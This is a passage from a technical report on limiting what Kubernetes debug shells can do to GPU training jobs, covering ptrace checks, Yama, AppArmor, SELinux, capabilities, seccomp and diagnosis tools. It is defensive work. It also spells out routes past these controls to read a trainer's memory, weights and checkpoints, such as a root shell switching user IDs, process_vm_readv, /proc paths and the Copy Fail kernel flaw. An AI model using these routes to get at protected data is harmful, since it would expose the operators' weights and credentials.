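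Qualys reported the flaw privately on 11 May, and a public exploit appeared soon after the kernel developers published the fix. Linux 7.0.8 included the fix on 15 May, according to the Linux kernel's changelog (2026). In *kernel task_exec_state*, a set of changes for Linux 7.2, Brauner (2026) moved the dumpable flag into a separate record that also holds the user namespace the check needs and lasts until the process is completely gone. Before this change, the kernel could also refuse a legitimate request about a process that had already exited.

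### Four shells and one trainer

The table applies these rules to a trainer that runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities. It assumes that the trainer is dumpable and visible from the shell, and that no AppArmor or SELinux rule blocks access. "Same user" means the group IDs match too.

| Shell | Attach to the trainer? | Read its memory? | Open its files through /proc/PID/root? |
|---|---|---|---|
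| Same user, Yama at 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same user, Yama at 1 | No, unless the trainer has allowed it | No, unless the trainer has allowed it | Yes |
| Different user, no capabilities | No | No | No |
| Any user with SYS_PTRACE | Yes, unless Yama is at 3 | Yes, unless Yama is at 3 | Yes, but only files that the shell's user may read |

Only the shell with a different user and no capabilities fails everywhere. It is also the least useful for debugging, since it shows little more than that the trainer exists.

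Debugging shells commonly run as the same user as the trainer, partly because administrators often set a non-root user for a whole pod as a security practice. An ephemeral container inherits that user unless its own settings override it, so the debugger has the trainer's user ID and can read the trainer's files without any capabilities. The restricted debugging profile doesn't prevent this, because the non-root user it requires may well be the trainer's. Sessions opened with kubectl exec also have the trainer's user ID by default.

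To separate the debug container from the trainer, an operator can use a custom profile to give it a different user and group, and can have the cluster reject containers that use the trainer's user and group. Many Python and native debuggers will then stop working unless they get SYS_PTRACE. The operator should also check that the capability takes effect for a non-root user.

The entry for files in the last row depends on each file's permissions, because SYS_PTRACE only gets the shell past the link at /proc/PID/root. A non-root shell whose user ID differs from the trainer's can't read a checkpoint that only the trainer's user may read, but a root shell with DAC_OVERRIDE can. The general profile often produces a root shell with both capabilities, because it adds SYS_PTRACE to the default capabilities of a debug image that runs as root.

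### Why root gets "permission denied"

In the tutorial *Kubernetes Ephemeral Containers and kubectl debug Command*, Mehraji adds a debugging container to a pod whose web server runs as user 65532. Although the debugger runs as root, shares the server's process namespace and can list all the server's processes, the shell prints "Permission denied" when Mehraji tries to list /proc/1/root.

The kernel denies access because 0 and 65532 are different user IDs. Root's default capabilities include DAC_OVERRIDE, but that doesn't exempt a caller from the ptrace access check required to follow the link. The old default profile, which Mehraji was using, doesn't add SYS_PTRACE.

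Mehraji solves the problem with the sysadmin profile, which grants much more than the task requires. The general profile adds SYS_PTRACE and would normally be enough. Running the debugger as user and group 65532 should also work without any added capability.

This refusal doesn't reliably protect a trainer. A root container's default capabilities usually include SETUID and SETGID, which let a process change its own user and group IDs arbitrarily (*capabilities(7)*). A root shell with both can take on the trainer's IDs and pass the comparison it had failed. To prevent this, the operator has to drop both capabilities, preferably along with all the others, and start the shell as a non-root user different from the trainer's.

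### What AppArmor and SELinux change

AppArmor, used by Ubuntu, and SELinux, used by Red Hat's distributions, are security modules that apply an administrator's policy to processes, whoever owns them. In the ptrace access check, they can refuse a caller whose IDs match the target's, but they can't allow one that has failed an earlier test. SYS_PTRACE exempts a caller from the tests of IDs and dumpability, but not from the modules' rules.

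AppArmor and SELinux policies also control read-mode ptrace access, which Yama doesn't. When the debugger has to share the trainer's user ID, such a policy is therefore one of the few ways to block its access to /proc/PID/root.

AppArmor assigns each container a profile, which can contain tracing rules that name other profiles and treat reading and attaching separately. containerd's default profile allows processes under it to trace each other. A trainer and an ordinary debug container usually both have this profile, so AppArmor doesn't block tracing between them unless the operator gives the debugger its own profile with no tracing rule for the trainer's profile.

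SELinux gives every process a label. Container runtimes add a pair of category numbers to the label to separate pods, so a process in one pod can't read another pod's processes even if both run as root. Containers within a pod usually have the same categories, so the operator again has to configure different labels to separate the trainer from the debugger. Red Hat's policy also has a deny_ptrace switch, which forbids attaching across the whole machine. It is about as restrictive as Yama's level 3, but an administrator can turn it off without a reboot.

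These rules can also stop a root shell with SYS_PTRACE from inspecting a trainer. The shell usually prints the same error as for a mismatch of IDs, but the audit log normally records the module's refusal. Adding capabilities won't help, but a privileged container often will, because runtimes normally start such containers without an AppArmor profile and with a very permissive SELinux label. The engineer may then conclude that the tool needed full privilege, although one extra rule would have been enough.

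### What SYS_ADMIN covers

SYS_ADMIN doesn't include SYS_PTRACE, so with SYS_ADMIN alone, a shell running under a different user ID from an ordinary trainer's still fails the ptrace access check against that trainer. SYS_ADMIN does give the shell many other powers over the system, several of which can make the check irrelevant.

Without SYS_ADMIN, the most obvious loss is the ability to mount filesystems. A process with that ability may be able to open a disk or network share directly, without going through the trainer. Whether it succeeds depends on which devices and networks the container can reach and on any AppArmor or SELinux rules against mounting, such as the one in containerd's default AppArmor profile.

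SYS_ADMIN also lets a process enter existing namespaces. Engineers do this with the nsenter tool to run commands as though they were inside another container. To enter the trainer's mount namespace through /proc, a shell needs SYS_ADMIN and SYS_CHROOT, and it must pass a read-mode ptrace access check to open the namespace's link. Without SYS_ADMIN, an engineer who passes the check can still look at the same files through /proc/PID/root. The engineer mainly loses convenience, because programs in the debug container won't find the trainer's libraries at their usual paths.

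A few tracing features require SYS_ADMIN in addition to permission to attach. With both, a debugger can copy or suspend the seccomp filter of the process it is tracing. Debugging a training job rarely requires these features, and suspending the filter would let the debugger make the trainer perform system calls that the operator had forbidden.

According to *capabilities(7)*, SYS_ADMIN lets a process change the device rules of control groups, which help keep an ordinary debug container away from the GPUs on an accelerator node. MKNOD, which runtimes commonly grant to root by default, lets a process create device files. A container with both capabilities might therefore gain access to a GPU that Kubernetes never assigned to it.

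### BPF and PERFMON

Linux 5.8 split two capabilities, BPF and PERFMON, from SYS_ADMIN so that monitoring tools wouldn't need all of its powers. BPF lets a process load small programs into the kernel, where they run on a chosen event, such as a system call. PERFMON lets a process use the kernel's performance-monitoring features, for instance to sample which function each program is executing. SYS_ADMIN still includes both so that older tools continue to work.

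Profilers often have both of these capabilities. Until recently, many also needed SYS_PTRACE to read /proc/PID/maps, which they use to turn memory addresses into function names. Nakryiko considered this excessive because SYS_PTRACE gives full control over other processes, and reported that large production operators disapprove of granting it even to system-wide profilers. The 2025 change lets a process with PERFMON read maps, environ and similar files without SYS_PTRACE, but doesn't let it attach to other processes or access /proc/PID/mem.

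The code lets a caller with PERFMON read these files even when the ptrace access check fails in read mode. An AppArmor or SELinux rule that forbids one container from reading another's processes therefore doesn't stop a profiler with PERFMON from reading them. To stop it, the policy would have to deny the profiler PERFMON.

The paragraph added to the kernel documentation in *docs,procfs* (Nakryiko, 2025) is less precise than the code. It lists SYS_PTRACE and PERFMON as the two ways to read another process's information under /proc, but a caller with matching IDs may need neither. It also applies the rule to all read-only information, but in the code PERFMON works only for files that describe a process's memory, so it doesn't open /proc/PID/root or the links to open files.

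PERFMON still carries risks on a production node. A root profiler with PERFMON and the default capabilities can read the environment variables of every process visible to it, including any storage credentials. If it also has BPF, the profiler can load tracing programs that read memory from inside the kernel, where the ptrace access check doesn't apply. These programs can observe the whole node, regardless of the profiler's process namespace.

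Granting PERFMON and BPF is still preferable to granting SYS_PTRACE for a profiler that security staff have reviewed, because the profiler can't take control of a trainer through ptrace. The advantage is much smaller in a general-purpose shell, where the user can load any tracing program. An operator who needs only stack samples can often grant PERFMON without BPF, and should then keep credentials out of the trainer's environment variables.

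## What do seccomp profiles and read-only filesystems add?

A seccomp profile can block a debugger's system calls even when the shell has the trainer's user ID and would pass the ptrace access check, which removing SYS_PTRACE can't do. But the default profiles on most current nodes allow the main tracing calls, so an operator who wants to block them has to write a custom profile. Neither seccomp nor a read-only filesystem stops a shell from reading checkpoints.

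### How a filter judges a system call

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each system call a process makes. According to *seccomp(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the filter receives the number of the call, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments. Most filters either allow a call or refuse it with an error code, but a filter can also kill the process, log the call and then allow it, or pass the decision to another program.

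If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest result. New processes inherit their parent's filters and keep them when they start another program, so an engineer can't escape a profile by opening a second shell.

A seccomp filter restricts only the system calls that its own process makes, so a strict profile on the trainer doesn't stop a debug container with a looser profile from copying the trainer's memory. The trainer's profile does restrict kubectl exec sessions in its container, because the runtime applies the container's profile to them.

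A seccomp filter can compare numbers but can't follow pointers. Many system calls take pointers as arguments, and for these the filter can check only the memory address, not the data stored there. If it could read the data, another thread might change it after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes this restriction as an advantage, but also warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox".

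This limit mattered in 2026, when a flaw called Copy Fail was found in Linux. It let any user who could open an AF_ALG socket, an interface to the kernel's encryption code, alter the cached contents of any file that user could read. A filter can refuse this socket type because programs normally pass it as a plain number, and Emily (2026) posted a short rule for this to a security mailing list. But an older call, socketcall, passes the number behind a pointer, where the filter can't read it. Docker (2026), whose software runs containers, first blocked socketcall completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Its next release allowed the call again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules, which the kernel checks when it creates the socket, whichever call the program used.

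### Which profile a container gets

Kubernetes offers three types of profile:

- Unconfined applies no filter.
- RuntimeDefault applies the default filter of the node's container runtime.
- Localhost applies a file that the operator has placed on the node's disk.

A container's own seccomp setting overrides the pod's, and a container without one inherits the pod's. According to Kubernetes, this also applies to ephemeral containers. If neither has a setting, the container runs Unconfined, unless the operator has configured the kubelet to use the runtime's default (Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*). Red Hat has enforced RuntimeDefault in OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, since release 4.12.

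If a team sets a seccomp profile on the trainer's container but not on the pod, an ephemeral debugging container inherits no profile and may run without a filter. The restricted debugging profile avoids this by setting the seccomp profile to RuntimeDefault. The sysadmin profile makes the container privileged, and privileged containers always run Unconfined, even if the pod sets a seccomp profile.

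### Why the default profile allows ptrace again

Docker's default profile originally blocked ptrace because a program that could trace another process in the same container could get a forbidden system call past the seccomp filter. A debugger can pause a process at a system call and substitute a different one. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel ran the filter before this substitution and didn't run it again.

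Blocking ptrace also kept programs away from flawed kernel code. According to the Launchpad bug report *Docker not built with seccomp*, an exploit for the 2016 kernel flaw CVE-2016-5195 worked on Ubuntu's build of Docker but failed on standard Docker. The exploit needed ptrace, and Ubuntu had built Docker without seccomp support.

Linux 4.8 fixed the order of the checks. In November 2018, Tiigi (2018), in *seccomp*, changed Docker's default profile to allow ptrace on kernels from 4.8 onwards, since the reason for blocking it had gone. The change reached users in Docker 19.03. (The kernel's own documentation still warns that the filter doesn't run again after a debugger's change, which is out of date.)

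The two calls that copy memory between processes, process_vm_readv and process_vm_writev, stayed blocked longer. *Enable `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` for kernel > 4.8*, a later change by clubby789, allowed them on the same kernels because they "seem to have been left behind". The old flaw had never been a strong reason to block them, since neither call can replace one system call with another.

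These changes were reasonable for developers debugging their own programs. On a production accelerator node, however, process_vm_readv is also a convenient way to copy weights out of a trainer's memory. The default filter no longer blocks it, so the ptrace access check and Yama have to.

### What current profiles do

Most Kubernetes nodes use containerd or a similar runtime instead of Docker, but the profiles have much in common. The copy of containerd's default profile in Google's node operating system allows ptrace and both memory-copying calls on kernel 4.8 and later, and Docker's profile code has the same rule.

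Docker's documentation still lists process_vm_readv and process_vm_writev as blocked and says that dropping SYS_PTRACE already blocks them. However, the code allows both calls, and a shell with the trainer's IDs may not need SYS_PTRACE to use them. Defaults also differ between runtimes and versions. *Add Podman's default seccomp policy* (Pyrgiotis, 2024) supplied a newer policy for machines running version 3 of Podman, another container tool, because that version's default refused ptrace. An operator should therefore test the calls on a real node.

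Under the default filter, a debug container without extra capabilities still can't mount filesystems, enter other namespaces, load programs into the kernel or use perf. Docker estimates that its profile disables about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Both runtimes also block pidfd_getfd in a container without SYS_PTRACE. The published attack on the flaw that Qualys disclosed in May 2026 used that call, so the default filter should have blocked that attack from an ordinary container.

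### Adding a capability also widens the filter

Docker's first default profile was the same for every container. An engineer who added SYS_PTRACE to use a debugger found that the filter still refused ptrace. Cormack, in *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*, expected such users to disable seccomp or make the container privileged, both of which grant far more than a debugger needs. From version 1.12, Docker has therefore allowed the relevant calls whenever a user adds a capability. containerd does the same:

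| Capability added | Calls that containerd's default filter then allows |
|---|---|
| SYS_PTRACE | pidfd_getfd, kcmp and process_madvise, plus the tracing calls on kernels older than 4.8 |
| SYS_ADMIN | 23 calls, including mount, setns, unshare, bpf and perf_event_open |
| PERFMON | perf_event_open |
| BPF | bpf |
| DAC_READ_SEARCH | open_by_handle_at, which Docker describes as the cause of an old container breakout |

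According to van Stijn in *seccomp*, PERFMON and BPF have separate entries so that some tracing tools can run with minimal privileges. With SYS_ADMIN, the same tools would get all 23 calls.

The seccomp filter can allow system calls that the shell's usable capabilities wouldn't justify. containerd builds the filter from the container's bounding set, which is the upper limit on the capabilities its processes can acquire. A non-root shell under the general debugging profile may have SYS_PTRACE in that set without being able to use it. The filter still allows pidfd_getfd, and the call succeeds if the shell can pass the ptrace access check and Yama's restrictions without that capability.

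Evans, in *Why strace doesn't work in Docker*, saw a similar effect on an older version of Docker. The strace command failed in an ordinary container but worked in one started with SYS_PTRACE. It still worked there after Evans dropped the capability, because the runtime had already installed the more permissive seccomp filter.

A Localhost profile is one way to avoid this. Kubernetes takes such profiles in the standard format for container runtimes, which does not support rules that depend on capabilities. Docker's own profile includes such rules, so an operator who copies it must decide on each one by hand.

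### A custom profile for a debug container

The safest starting point for a seccomp profile is a list of allowed system calls, with every other call refused. The Linux manual recommends this because a list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever the kernel adds a dangerous one. x86-64 processors also accept system calls under more than one numbering scheme, so a rule that refuses ptrace under one scheme may leave it available under another.

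For a shell that should not trace anything, the operator can take the runtime's default list and leave out these calls:

| Call to refuse | What it does | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| ptrace | Controls another process | Live debugging with gdb; strace |
| process_vm_readv | Copies another process's memory | py-spy, which samples the call stacks of Python programs |
| process_vm_writev | Changes another process's memory | Tools that insert code into a running program |
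| pidfd_getfd | Duplicates another process's open file or connection | A few specialised tools |
| perf_event_open | Samples what the processor is executing | perf |
| bpf | Loads a program into the kernel | bpftrace and similar tracers |

The last two are already absent unless the container has the matching capability. With all six refused, gdb can still open a core dump saved to a file, and the shell can still list processes and read logs.

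The error code a seccomp filter returns affects how easily an engineer can tell why a call failed. Most defaults return "operation not permitted", the same error as a failed ptrace access check. Kubernetes' example local profile returns code 38, "function not implemented", which makes it clearer that no extra capability will help. Some programs respond to that code by trying an older call, so the operator should test the tools that engineers are expected to use. The kernel documentation suggests finding out which calls a program needs by logging calls without refusing any.

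The profile also has to be on the node before anyone needs it. If the file is missing, Kubernetes can't create the container and reports CreateContainerError. The engineer then has to try again under a new container name while the job is idle.

Even when the filter refuses all six calls, a shell that passes the ptrace access check can still read the trainer's memory through /proc/PID/mem, using the same calls it would use to read any other file.

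### Why a filter can't single out a checkpoint

A seccomp filter can't distinguish a log from a checkpoint by path when a shell opens the file, because the filter receives only the path's address in the process's memory. When the shell reads from the open file, the system call identifies it by a small number that the kernel assigned, and the same number may refer to a log in one process and a checkpoint in another. Blocking all file opens would stop almost every program from starting, including the shell.

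Linux 5.13 introduced Landlock, a security module that lets a process limit its own file access to particular directories. Van Stijn (2022) merged a change that allows Landlock's system calls in Docker's default seccomp profile, and the change's description presents Landlock as filling this gap in seccomp. A launcher could use Landlock to restrict a debug shell to its own tools and a scratch directory. However, a process under Landlock can't trace or inspect processes outside its own sandbox, so the shell would also lose most of its view of the trainer.

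A seccomp filter can also forward a call to a supervisor, a separate program that reads the path and decides whether to allow the call. Because the path might change before the kernel uses it, the supervisor has to open the permitted file itself and pass the open file to the shell. This would let the operator set different rules for logs and checkpoints, but the operator would have to write and maintain a security-critical program that handles every file the shell opens.

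### Read-only root filesystems

A container's root filesystem is the directory tree that comes from its image. Runtimes normally add a writable layer, so programs can change files while the container runs. If the operator sets readOnlyRootFilesystem, the runtime mounts the tree read-only.

On the trainer's container, a read-only filesystem stops a user in a kubectl exec session from replacing the training script or a library on disk, and makes it harder to install tools. The user can still read every file they could read before. They may not need to install much, because most trainer images include Python, which will run any code they type.

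Several places usually stay writable:

- The checkpoint directory, because the trainer has to save its work there.
- Scratch space, often at /tmp, because many programs fail without it.
- Shared memory at /dev/shm.
- Parts of /proc, including /proc/PID/mem for a process that passes the ptrace access check.

A kernel flaw can also bypass a read-only mount. One such flaw, Copy Fail, let an attacker with only read permission on a file change the copy that the kernel keeps in memory. Other containers that used the same file, for example because their images shared a layer, could then be served the altered version.

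An ephemeral debug container doesn't inherit the trainer's read-only setting, because it has its own root filesystem and Kubernetes has no pod-wide version of the setting. None of the built-in debugging profiles turns it on, so the container normally starts with a writable root, where engineers can install anything they can download. A custom debugging profile can make that root read-only. Engineers will then need a scratch volume for traces and dumps, which the team has to declare when it creates the pod, because nobody can add a volume to a running pod.

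Making the debug container's root filesystem read-only, or mounting the checkpoint volume read-only there, does not protect the trainer's files. A shell that passes the read-mode ptrace access check can still reach the trainer's writable mount of the volume through /proc/PID/root.

The table compares these restrictions one at a time. Unless noted otherwise, each row describes an ephemeral container that shares the trainer's process namespace, runs with the trainer's user and group IDs, and has no capabilities, on a node with Yama's `ptrace_scope` set to 0. Changes to the job include stopping the trainer, altering its memory and writing to its files.

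| Restriction | Stops changes to the job? | Stops reads of its memory? | Stops reads of its files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SYS_PTRACE | No | No | No |
| User and group different from the trainer's | Yes, except to mounted files that any user may write | Yes, except shared memory that any user may read | Yes, except mounted files that any user may read |
| Yama at 2 | Partly: the shell can still stop the trainer and write to its files | Yes, except shared memory | No |
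| Runtime's default seccomp profile | No | No, on kernels from 4.8 | No |
| Seccomp profile that refuses tracing calls | Partly: it blocks debuggers, but the shell can still stop the trainer and write to its files | Partly: /proc/PID/mem remains | No |
| AppArmor or SELinux rule against inspecting the trainer | Partly: stopping the trainer and writing to shared volumes need separate rules | Yes, except shared memory | Only through /proc |
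| Read-only root on the trainer's container | Partly: it protects the program's files on disk | No | No |
| Read-only root on the debug container | No, but it hinders the installation of tools | No | No |
| Checkpoints mounted read-only in the debug container | Partly: the trainer's own mount stays writable through /proc | No | No |

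## Which diagnoses of a training job survive these limits?

An engineer in a constrained shell can still diagnose most hangs in a training job if the job itself or a helper program collects the evidence. The engineer can no longer attach to a trainer and explore it freely, which matters most for a fault that nobody has seen before.

*FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 127 errors and 135 slowdowns in 3,047 jobs run over three months on a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs at the Chinese company Ant Group. GPUs and their driver caused 63 of the errors. Another 53 were network errors, 36 of which appeared as hangs in NCCL, the NVIDIA library that many training jobs use to move data between GPUs. The remaining 11 came from checkpoint storage or the operating system. Of the slowdowns, 78 were lasting regressions, typically after a software change, and 57 were sudden drops in speed.

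At Meta, by contrast, more than 60% of communication timeouts start on the CPU side, according to *Flight Recorder*, a blog post from the PyTorch training framework project. For example, a data loader may stall, or one process may take a different path through the code and skip an exchange that the others are waiting for. Network and hardware problems cause another 20–30%. Part of the difference arises because Cui and colleagues' error categories cover only the operating system, GPUs and network, while Meta's timeouts include bugs in training code. Meta's figures are more encouraging for a constrained shell, because a CPU-side fault usually shows up in a call stack, the list of functions that a thread is in the middle of running.

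### Seven needs and their tools

In the table, a rank is one trainer process in a job, usually with one GPU. A collective operation, or collective, is an exchange among all the ranks in a group, such as summing their results. The "restricted container" is an ephemeral container under the restricted debugging profile. It shares the trainer's process namespace but has a different user ID and no GPU.

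| Need | Usual tool | What the tool needs | Works in the restricted container? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck Python thread | py-spy, which reads Python call stacks from outside | SYS_PTRACE, or the trainer's user and group IDs and a Yama setting that allows attaching | No | Stack traces from a helper or from the trainer itself |
| A stuck collective | Flight Recorder, PyTorch's log of recent collectives; CUDA-GDB, NVIDIA's GPU debugger | Read permission for the log; at least py-spy's access for CUDA-GDB | The log does, if the shell may read it; CUDA-GDB doesn't | Counters inside the communication library |
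| A slow rank | PyTorch Profiler; Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's system-wide profiler | Often no extra capability, but somebody has to start the profiler with the trainer or inside it | No | Timings that the job records continuously |
| GPU faults | nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status command; the kernel log | GPU device files; usually the SYSLOG capability for the log | No | Metrics and driver errors from a program on the node |
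| Network faults | NCCL tests, which send trial data between GPUs; the network cards' error counters | Free GPUs for the tests; the node's network devices for the counters | Mostly no | Exported counters; traces from the communication library |
| Memory growth | Totals in /proc; an allocation profiler | Nothing for the totals; code in the trainer, or access like py-spy's, for the allocations | Totals only | An allocation history that the trainer keeps |
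| A crash | gdb on a core dump | Read permission for the dump | Yes, if the shell gets the dump | A traceback that the trainer writes as it fails |

If the container ran with the trainer's user and group IDs and Yama's `ptrace_scope` were set to 0, it could normally run py-spy, but its shell could also read the trainer's files.

### Reading a Python stack from outside

py-spy gets a call stack without running any code in the trainer. It works roughly as follows:

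1. It reads /proc/PID/maps to find where the Python interpreter sits in the trainer's memory.
2. It identifies the Python version, which determines where the interpreter keeps its list of threads.
3. It copies the record of each thread, normally with process_vm_readv, and follows the pointers in it from the current function to the one that called it, and so on up.
4. It looks up the function name, file and line number for each entry.

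The trainer's developers don't have to prepare anything, and the method works even if the trainer is completely stuck. By default, py-spy briefly pauses the trainer so that the stack doesn't change while py-spy copies it. A non-blocking mode avoids the pause but may occasionally produce a garbled stack.

Profiling a hung trainer with py-spy can produce an empty result, because py-spy leaves out idle threads when it records a profile and a hung trainer's threads often look idle. *Profiling with py-spy*, from the documentation for Ray, a system that runs Python programs across many machines, traces one such error to a sleeping process. The dump command is better for a hang because it lists every thread once.

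By default, py-spy prints function names, file names and line numbers, which are fairly harmless. With an extra option it also prints local variables, which can include storage paths, access tokens or pieces of training data. Large tensors normally appear only as a type and an address. But the access py-spy needs covers all of the trainer's memory, so an operator who gives a shell that access exposes far more than stack traces.

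Ray's page lists SYS_PTRACE as a requirement and has instructions to add it to the containers of the head and worker pods. It also notes that the baseline and restricted Pod Security Standards, two levels of rules that a Kubernetes cluster can enforce, forbid adding this capability. A team whose cluster enforces either level needs an exemption to follow the instructions. With one, the training code itself holds SYS_PTRACE for as long as the job runs, even if engineers use the profiler for only a few minutes.

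CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, grants the SYS_PTRACE capability in advance to the Slurm compute pods in SUNK, its product for running the supercomputing job scheduler Slurm on Kubernetes. In the company's profiling tutorial, last modified in September 2026, operators also run a privileged container on every node to set Yama's ptrace_scope to 0.

Yama at 1 or 2 lets a process with SYS_PTRACE attach, so it isn't obvious why the tutorial needs both that capability and a lower ptrace_scope. The reason is probably that the capability belongs to the compute container, while engineers run py-spy in a separate debug container that doesn't inherit it. One of the tutorial's remedies for "Permission Denied" is to create the debug container with the general profile. That profile adds SYS_PTRACE, so a root user in the container should be able to run py-spy without anyone lowering ptrace_scope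 for the whole node. CoreWeave warns against leaving the privileged container running, but even after it is deleted, the kernel keeps the new ptrace_scope value until somebody resets it or the machine restarts.

### Python's own way in

Python 3.14 added a built-in interface for debugging a live process, proposed in *PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024). The debugger writes the path of a script into the target's memory and sets a flag. The interpreter runs the script when it next reaches a point where it can do so safely. Python's standard debugger, pdb, can use this interface to attach to a running program by its process ID.

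Python's remote debugging interface is still subject to the limits on a constrained shell. According to Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol*, the debugger on Linux needs SYS_PTRACE or equivalent privileges. If the debugger runs in a debug container, the debugging script must also exist in the trainer's filesystem, not only the debugger's, because the trainer opens it.

It is also a poor tool for most hangs. A thread waiting inside NCCL or for a storage system isn't executing Python code, so it never reaches the point where the interpreter would run the script. py-spy doesn't need the thread to reach that point.

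The discussion thread *PEP 768* explains that the debugger passes a file instead of the code itself so that an attacker who can already write to a process's memory can't use that access to run arbitrary code. This is sensible, but a legitimate user of the interface still runs code with access to everything the trainer can reach, including the weights. Python offers an environment variable, a command-line option and a build option to disable the interface. There is little reason to leave it on in a production trainer, where py-spy or a helper can supply stacks.

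### Comparing ranks and looking inside the GPU

One rank's call stack is rarely enough to diagnose a hang in a job with a thousand ranks, so FLARE automatically compares stacks across ranks. A small tracing program, the daemon, runs with each training process and checks whether operations finish in time. If one doesn't, or if a daemon stops reporting, a central program compares the ranks' stacks. If rank 0 has stopped in a non-communication function while every other rank is waiting in a collective, the fault is on rank 0's machine. In Cui and colleagues' breakdown, this comparison diagnoses 74 of the 127 errors.

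The other 53 were network errors, for which comparing stacks isn't enough, because all ranks can be waiting in the same collective. The usual next step is to kill the job and run NCCL tests in every communication group it had set up. At Ant Group, such a search can take over half an hour with about a thousand GPUs. FLARE leaves the job hanging and inspects it:

1. The daemon attaches CUDA-GDB to the stuck training process.
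2. A script reads the GPU registers in which NCCL's code keeps count of its steps. (Registers are the small storage slots that a processor computes with.)
3. The central program compares the counts. In a ring all-reduce, a common collective in which each GPU passes chunks of data to its neighbour, the connection with the lowest count points to the faulty GPUs.

All GPUs run this search at the same time, so it shouldn't take longer in a larger job. It also doesn't require a special build of NCCL with debugging information, which would slow down normal training.

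Cui and colleagues tested the method on 16 A100 GPUs in two servers. They ran a program that only communicated, and suspended one GPU to imitate a fault. FLARE took 29.4 to 309.2 seconds to find it. The time depended on whether the ring spanned both servers and on which NCCL protocol the program used, because two of the three protocols require the script to read many more threads.

The comparison with half an hour is imperfect because one figure comes from 16 GPUs and the other from about a thousand. The search runs in parallel, so similar times seem plausible at the larger scale. But the experiment covered only ring all-reduce, and other collectives would probably need their own scripts.

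CUDA-GDB extends gdb, so it needs at least the same permission to attach, and a seccomp profile that blocks ptrace will stop it. It can read GPU memory as well as registers, which makes it one of the least suitable tools for a constrained shell. In FLARE, a script attaches CUDA-GDB after a job hangs, and engineers receive the name of a suspect machine, so they don't need to use the debugger themselves.

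FLARE diagnoses slowdowns without attaching a debugger. Its daemon loads into the training process at start-up and times selected Python functions and GPU operations. This slowed language-model training by 0.43% on average on 1,024 GPUs. In a week with 113 jobs, it correctly diagnosed nine regressions and raised two false alarms. In one job, a developer had left a profiling timer switched on. Disabling it raised GPU utilisation from 41.4% to 42.5%, a change too small to notice in training speed on a busy cluster.

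### Records that the trainer keeps about itself

A process needs no special permission to record its own activity, so PyTorch's Flight Recorder can log collectives from within the training job. Each rank keeps a fixed-size log in CPU memory and overwrites the oldest entries. Each entry records the type of collective, the size and data type of its inputs and outputs, the call stack that launched it, and whether it has been scheduled on the CPU, started on the GPU, or completed.

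If a collective runs past its time limit, 10 minutes by default, PyTorch can make every rank save its log. The fr_trace tool then compares the logs and lists any rank that missed a collective or launched a different one. At Meta, nearly every such timeout produces a complete set of logs. Engineers can also request the logs before the timeout, for instance by writing to a named pipe.

A case at Meta shows why the log includes call stacks. Some GPUs were stuck in one version of a collective called all-to-all and the rest in another, so engineers first asked why the GPUs had chosen different versions. The call stacks showed that the GPUs were in two consecutive operations. Because of wrong input sizes, some had finished the first operation early and moved on to the second.

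The constrained shell only needs read access to the saved logs. An operator can have the trainer write them to a small separate volume, then mount that volume in the debug container without mounting the checkpoints. The logs record the sizes of the tensors that ranks exchange, but not their contents. They also show something about the structure of the training code, and a reader may infer part of the model's architecture from this and the tensor sizes.

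Flight Recorder doesn't record what the CPU was doing when the time ran out, so PyTorch recommends pairing it with call stacks from a tool like py-spy. Flight Recorder can also be inconclusive for network faults, which sometimes leave every rank with the same entry, marked as started but not completed.

PyTorch's debug server provides some of the missing diagnostics. *Distributed Debug Server*, a post on the project's developer forum, describes a small web service on every rank and a front end on rank 0 that queries all the services at once. The server offers Python stacks, mixed Python and C++ stacks from py-spy, Flight Recorder logs and an on-demand profiler. The developers have tested it for 100,000 ranks with simple requests, and expect large traces to be much slower.

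The server needs no permission to attach for its plain Python stacks, because each process reports on itself. But if the code that answers a request needs the interpreter's global lock, it can't run while a stuck thread holds that lock. The py-spy option is more robust, but it does need permission to attach. If the trainer starts py-spy, py-spy runs as the trainer's child, so with Yama set to 1 the trainer would have to explicitly allow it to attach.

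An operator also has to limit who can reach the service. Its network port is open to every container in the pod, so a shell in the debug container could use every function the server offers, including the profiler.

### A probe in the communication library

*CCL-D* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves the recording one layer down, into the communication library. Its probe counts how many pieces of data each GPU has sent and received during a collective. The GPU writes these counts to ordinary CPU memory, where a background thread reads them and sends them to a central program, so nobody has to attach to a process.

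The central program looks first for a rank that never entered the collective. If every rank entered and every rank is stuck, the suspected cause is the rank with the fewest sends and receives. In slow jobs, the cause is often the rank that spends the least time communicating, because its computation is slow and the other ranks are already waiting when it arrives.

In the month before Ant Group introduced CCL-D, engineers took an average of 47 hours to trace each of four hangs and 74 hours to trace each of four slowdowns. In a month with CCL-D, the system diagnosed 18 hangs in about six minutes each and 10 slowdowns in about two minutes each. The jobs used between 16 and 4,000 GPUs. The faults differed between the two months, so comparing the times gives only a rough estimate of the speedup. Most of the six minutes is a deliberate wait. The system raises no alarm until a collective has been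 stuck for five minutes, because 97% of the stalls that last longer never recover.

Gu and colleagues also compared CCL-D with older methods in a test on 16 devices. Call-stack analysis identified all three kinds of hang but none of the three kinds of slowdown, because the stacks on a slow rank look the same as those on other ranks. A helper that returns only stack traces would miss these slowdowns too.

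CCL-D itself identifies the affected GPU but not the faulty switch or cable that caused the problem. The operator also has to maintain a modified communication library, though the probe slows training by less than 1%. CCL-D discloses only minor details: counts, rates, data sizes and operation names.

### Automatic stack dumps

Two other Chinese companies combine this kind of tracing with automatic use of py-spy. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's system, which has run since October 2024. The system records the progress of each data transfer, typically every 100 milliseconds. It checks at most ten ranks per job for trouble, because a stall spreads to the whole job almost at once.

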